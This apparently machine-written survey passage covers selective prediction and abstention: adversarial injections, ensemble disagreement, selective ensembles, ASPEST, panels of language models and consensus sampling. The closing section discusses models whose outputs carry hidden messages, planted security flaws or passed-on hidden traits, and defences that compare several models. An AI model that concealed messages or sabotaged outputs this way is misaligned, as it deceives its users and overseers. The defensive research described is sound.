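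Without free abstention on injected inputs, the task would be hopeless even for cut-offs, because an adversary can always present the middle of the remaining gap, where a learner that has to answer can do no better than guess. When abstaining on injected inputs is free, the consistent selective strategy makes no mistakes on cut-offs and abstains about 14 times on 1,000 clean inputs, as CAL did. Correctly labelled injections can only narrow the gap further. On the two arcs, however, the strategy abstains on every new clean input, so a general method must risk some mistakes.

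If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can measure how much uncertainty remains. The hypotheses in the version space V shatter a set of k inputs if they can label it in all 2ᵏ possible ways. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that they shatter k random clean inputs, so that ρ₁(V) is the probability of the disagreement region. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine these probabilities into one sum:

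Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V)

For each input, the learner calculates the sum that each label would leave. If both sums would be large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger sum, so a mistake reduces the sum by at least a fixed factor. Since the sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. On average it abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs, where T is the number of rounds. For lines in the plane, d = 3, so with T = 10,000 and β = T the learner makes at most 96 mistakes and abstains on an average of at most two clean inputs. These bounds hold however many inputs the adversary injects, including for the two arcs.

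Not knowing the clean distribution makes the problem much harder. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, against an adversary who fixes all injections in advance. They also proved that for some classes with d = 1, every learner makes on the order of T^a mistakes or T^(1−a) abstentions on clean inputs, for any a between 0 and 1. Blanchard and colleagues then closed the remaining gap with a version of their sum that counts shattered sets among the inputs already seen. The table omits constants in every row and logarithms in the third.

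| Result | Clean distribution | Mistakes | Abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | known | d log T | 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | unknown | √(dT) | √(dT) |

For d = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100. If the adversary can react to the learner's answers and the clean distribution is unknown, guarantees exist only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. The mistake bound for linear classifiers contains p⁵ log⁵ T, where p is the number of dimensions. Even for p = 2, this term is far larger than the number of rounds when T = 10,000.

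All these results assume noiseless labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs and gives what it describes as the first theoretical analysis with noisy labels. For cut-offs, it analyzes a learner that abstains where plausible hypotheses disagree. The main difficulty is deciding when to discard a hypothesis, since any single label may be wrong.

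The feedback in this model also differs from the hospital's. Blanchard and colleagues' example is a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and soon receives the right answer. They obtain nearly the same guarantee against injections fixed in advance if the label stays hidden after an abstention. In the hospital, the expert looks at a scan only when the classifier abstains. The consistent selective strategy can work with the hospital's feedback, but the newer learners need feedback on their mistakes to improve.

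## Checking agreement with a handful of trained networks

Every agreement rule so far depends on a way to search the hypothesis class, such as a linear program or a Lipschitz bound on the head. No comparable method exists for whole deep networks, and a vast number of them fit the same labels. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) call an exhaustive survey of such networks infeasible because the number of separate solutions that training can reach grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

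An exact answer would also help the hospital little. The class of whole networks contains every linear head on the fixed embedding, so its agreement region can't be larger than the one for linear heads, which was almost empty.

The practical substitute for checking every network that fits the training labels is to train several from different random starting points and abstain when their predictions differ. The networks that training tends to produce are usually much more alike than the full set that fits the labels.

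If two networks fit every known label but disagree about a scan, the scan is in the disagreement region. If 20 such networks agree about it, a 21st may still disagree, so agreement among any finite number of them doesn't prove that every network that fits the labels agrees.

### What 20 agreeing networks show

Agreement among a sample of networks does limit how common dissenters can be. Suppose a share q of all possible training runs would produce a network that doesn't label a certain scan benign. If 20 independent runs all give "benign", the 95% upper bound on q follows from the calculation used earlier to certify an error rate, with training runs in place of labelled examples:

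(1 − q)²⁰ ≥ 0.05, so q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

| Networks, all agreeing | Upper bound on the share of dissenters |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound applies to one scan at a time. If 1,000 scans in the archive each had a dissenting share of 14%, an average of about 49 would still get 20 identical labels. The bound also covers only networks from the same training procedure. In the experiments by Lockfisch and colleagues, for example, the 50 networks in each group differ only in the initial weights of their last layer. Their agreement gives no information about networks with a different design or different training images.

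### Selective ensembles

If a rule requires 20 networks to give the same label, a single unusual network can force an abstention. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a less strict rule, which predicts the label that retrained networks would give most often and abstains when the vote is too close to identify that label.

Their method counts the votes for the two most common labels and computes the probability that a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly, in either direction. The ensemble answers if this probability is at most α, which they set to 5%. For a 9–1 vote among ten networks, the probability is 2.1%, so the ensemble answers. For an 8–2 vote, it is 10.9%, so the ensemble abstains. With 20 networks, a 15–5 vote is enough for an answer. With five, the probability is 6.25% even for a unanimous vote, so the ensemble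 abstains on every input.

For any input, the probability over the random choice of networks that the ensemble answers with a label other than the most common one is at most α. If ensembles abstain on an average share β of inputs, two separately trained ensembles give different outputs on at most 2(α + β) of them, including inputs where one abstains and the other answers. With α = 5% and β = 4%, the bound is 18%.

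Black and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets, mostly from finance and medicine. They trained 200 or 500 networks per data set and drew ensembles from them. The table shows results on four of the data sets for networks that differ only in their random seed. The fifth column is calculated from the reported accuracy and abstention rates.

| Data set | Inputs on which some single networks differed | Abstention, 10 networks | Abstention, 20 networks | Selective risk, 20 networks | Error rate of 20 networks that always answer |
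|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 20.5% | 25.3% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Seizure detection | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

No two selective ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test input. When the networks differed in one training example instead of in their seed, ensembles of 20 abstained on 1.0% to 7.9% of inputs.

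The Warfarin row shows that consistent predictions can still be inaccurate. The ensemble answers 97% of the cases, and any retrained ensemble would very probably give the same answers, but 31% of those answers are wrong. Abstaining removed the cases where the predicted label depended on the random seed, but most of the errors were in cases where it didn't.

### Errors that trained networks share

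Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule that predicts how many errors comparing two networks can reveal. If an ensemble is well calibrated, two of its networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. With two classes, half of each network's errors therefore go undetected. Suppose each network is wrong on 8% of inputs and they disagree on 8%. Exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree, so each is wrong alone on 4% of inputs, and both are wrong on another 4%. Answering only when they agree reduces the selective risk from 8% to 4/92, or 4.3%.

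Their own tests used five kinds of medical images and four network designs, with 50 networks for each combination. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Ensembles of two, five or ten networks answered only when unanimous. Larger ensembles answered fewer images and were generally right more often on those they answered. But on chest X-rays, every network gave some images the same wrong label, so no ensemble of these networks could detect those errors.

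All of these networks started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same images, so their shared mistakes aren't surprising. Training more networks the same way would show more precisely which label they most often predict, but it wouldn't make that label more likely to be right.

### Buying labels after the data have changed

Suppose the hospital has a network trained on another clinic's scans, which differ from its own. It can buy a few labels, adapt the network and abstain when the network is still uncertain. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *ASPEST*, call this problem active selective prediction. They found that labelling only the most uncertain inputs made networks fairly accurate but overconfident, while labelling a diverse set avoided overconfidence but gave lower accuracy.

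ASPEST starts with five copies of the original network and trains each a little further, with different random choices. At regular intervals it records the class probabilities that each copy gives every input in the pool, and it averages all these records. It then repeats three steps, ten times by default:

1. Buy labels for the inputs whose two highest average probabilities are closest.
2. Train the five networks on the bought labels together with the original training data, and start a new average.
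3. Train them further on a random selection of pool inputs whose highest average probability is at least 0.9 but below 1, using the averaged probabilities as targets.

Using probabilities as targets in step 3, instead of treating each prediction as certain, makes the networks less overconfident. At the end, ASPEST answers when the highest average probability reaches a threshold. This confidence rule doesn't require the networks to agree. If four networks give "benign" a probability of 99% and the fifth gives it 30%, the average is 85%, so ASPEST answers "benign" at a threshold of 80%.

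In the hardest test, the original network, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, had to read the house numbers in SVHN. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 24.7%. Without new labels, a confidence threshold could keep 90% accuracy on only about 0.1% of the images. After people labelled 1,000 images, ASPEST reached 90% accuracy while leaving 5.1% of all the images to people, including those 1,000. Most of this gain came from a better classifier, since the adapted ensemble was 89.2% accurate even without abstaining.

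Chen and colleagues tested the method on six groups of data sets. The next table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, where 100 is perfect, for four of the groups.

| Task | Labels bought | Best alternative | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 100 | 79.4 | 88.8 |
| Photographs to clip art | 500 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 500 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Otto product categories | 500 | 87.9 | 88.3 |

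The gains on the last two tasks are small. On the digits with 100 labels, averaging over training without step 3 did not improve on an ordinary ensemble of five (78.1 against 78.6). Step 3 without averaging gave 83.8, and the two together gave 88.8.

No direct successor seems to have appeared by October 2026. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) also requests labels, one per batch, while a network adapts to changed images, but it reports error rates over all images, without abstention. On artificially degraded ImageNet photographs, its average error was 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points lower than an earlier method's with the same labeling budget.

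### Panels of language models

Users of language models can make the same check without training anything, by asking several models the same question. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, did this with four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). Each attempted every problem once, without seeing the others' work. The table shows the results when the panel answered only if all four models agreed. The coverage figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are calculated from other numbers in the paper.

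| Questions | Coverage | Correct answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 13% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 48% | 70.2% |

On GPQA, the panel answered only about 26 of 198 questions and got six of them wrong. The most common answer among 12 samples from Qwen was right on just 33% of the questions, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The way Liu obtained or graded the answers may therefore account for part of the poor result.

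Liu also gives a formula for the share of questions on which M models all give the same wrong answer. Let a be their average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, and s the probability that a model that errs chooses the most tempting wrong answer. With h = 1/ρ − 1,

share = sᴹ · product of ((1 − a)h + j) / (h + j), for j from 0 to M − 1

Suppose four models are each 90% accurate and ρ is 0.5, so h = 1. The probability that all four are wrong is 0.1/1 · 1.1/2 · 2.1/3 · 3.1/4, or 3.0%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. With only two possible answers, s is 1, so the models give the same wrong answer whenever they are all wrong. Using eight models reduces the probability of this only to 1.6%. If s is 0.6, four models agree on a wrong answer 0.4% of the time.

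A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Liu measured 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 within one family and 0.68 between repeated samples from one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models and measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where chance would give 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of better models makes fewer mistakes but may detect a smaller share of them.

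Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the models don't answer independently. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied a system in which language models revise their answers to medical questions over several rounds. A randomly chosen right consensus had a higher final level of agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A score based on how the consensus had formed ranked the right one higher 70% of the time. When the models were shown retrieved evidence against their answer, they changed 3% to 6% of the right answers and only 14% to 27% of the wrong ones.

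The same problem arises with a single model. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) warns against stopping a model's reasoning once its provisional answer stays the same at several successive points, because those answers are based on mostly the same reasoning. Agreement among separately sampled solutions is better evidence, and *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when that agreement is strong enough for the model to answer.

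### Consensus sampling

A language model's output may contain a hidden message or a planted security flaw that no inspection can find. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the probabilities that several models give to the same output. The algorithm takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are sound, without knowing which:

1. Choose a model at random and draw an output y from it.
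2. Compute the probability of y under every model. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
3. Otherwise try again, and abstain after R failed attempts.

With three models, two of them sound, an output with probabilities 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 under the three models passes step 2 with probability 0.225/0.25, or 90%. An output with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.001 under each of the others passes only 0.3% of the time.

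The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance of returning y in one attempt is its average probability over all k models multiplied by the ratio in step 2. This equals the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average under any s sound models. Summing over all unsafe outputs and R attempts gives the bound. If two of three models are sound, each with a risk of one in a million, and R is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

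The safety bound holds for any s, but limiting abstention requires that most of the models be sound and that the sound models' outputs overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are sound and their overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting this below 1% requires R = 44, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the sound models' average risk.

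For classifiers that always give one definite label, the algorithm reduces to a vote. It can return a label only if more than k − s models give it, which ensures that at least one sound model does. But that model may be wrong about this input, and if all the models give the same wrong label, the algorithm returns it.

In an image test with 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4. With so few prompts, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe pictures reaches 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the test doesn't show how often the algorithm would abstain with different models.

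Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, and consider short or tightly constrained answers more suitable. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the algorithm to return one of the rejected outputs after R failures. If the models don't overlap at all, the original algorithm abstains, but the changed one may return an output that only one model would produce. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies the overlap idea to each token, to keep a hidden trait of one model from passing to another through training data. Requiring both reference models to support a token led to far more abstentions than a looser rule.
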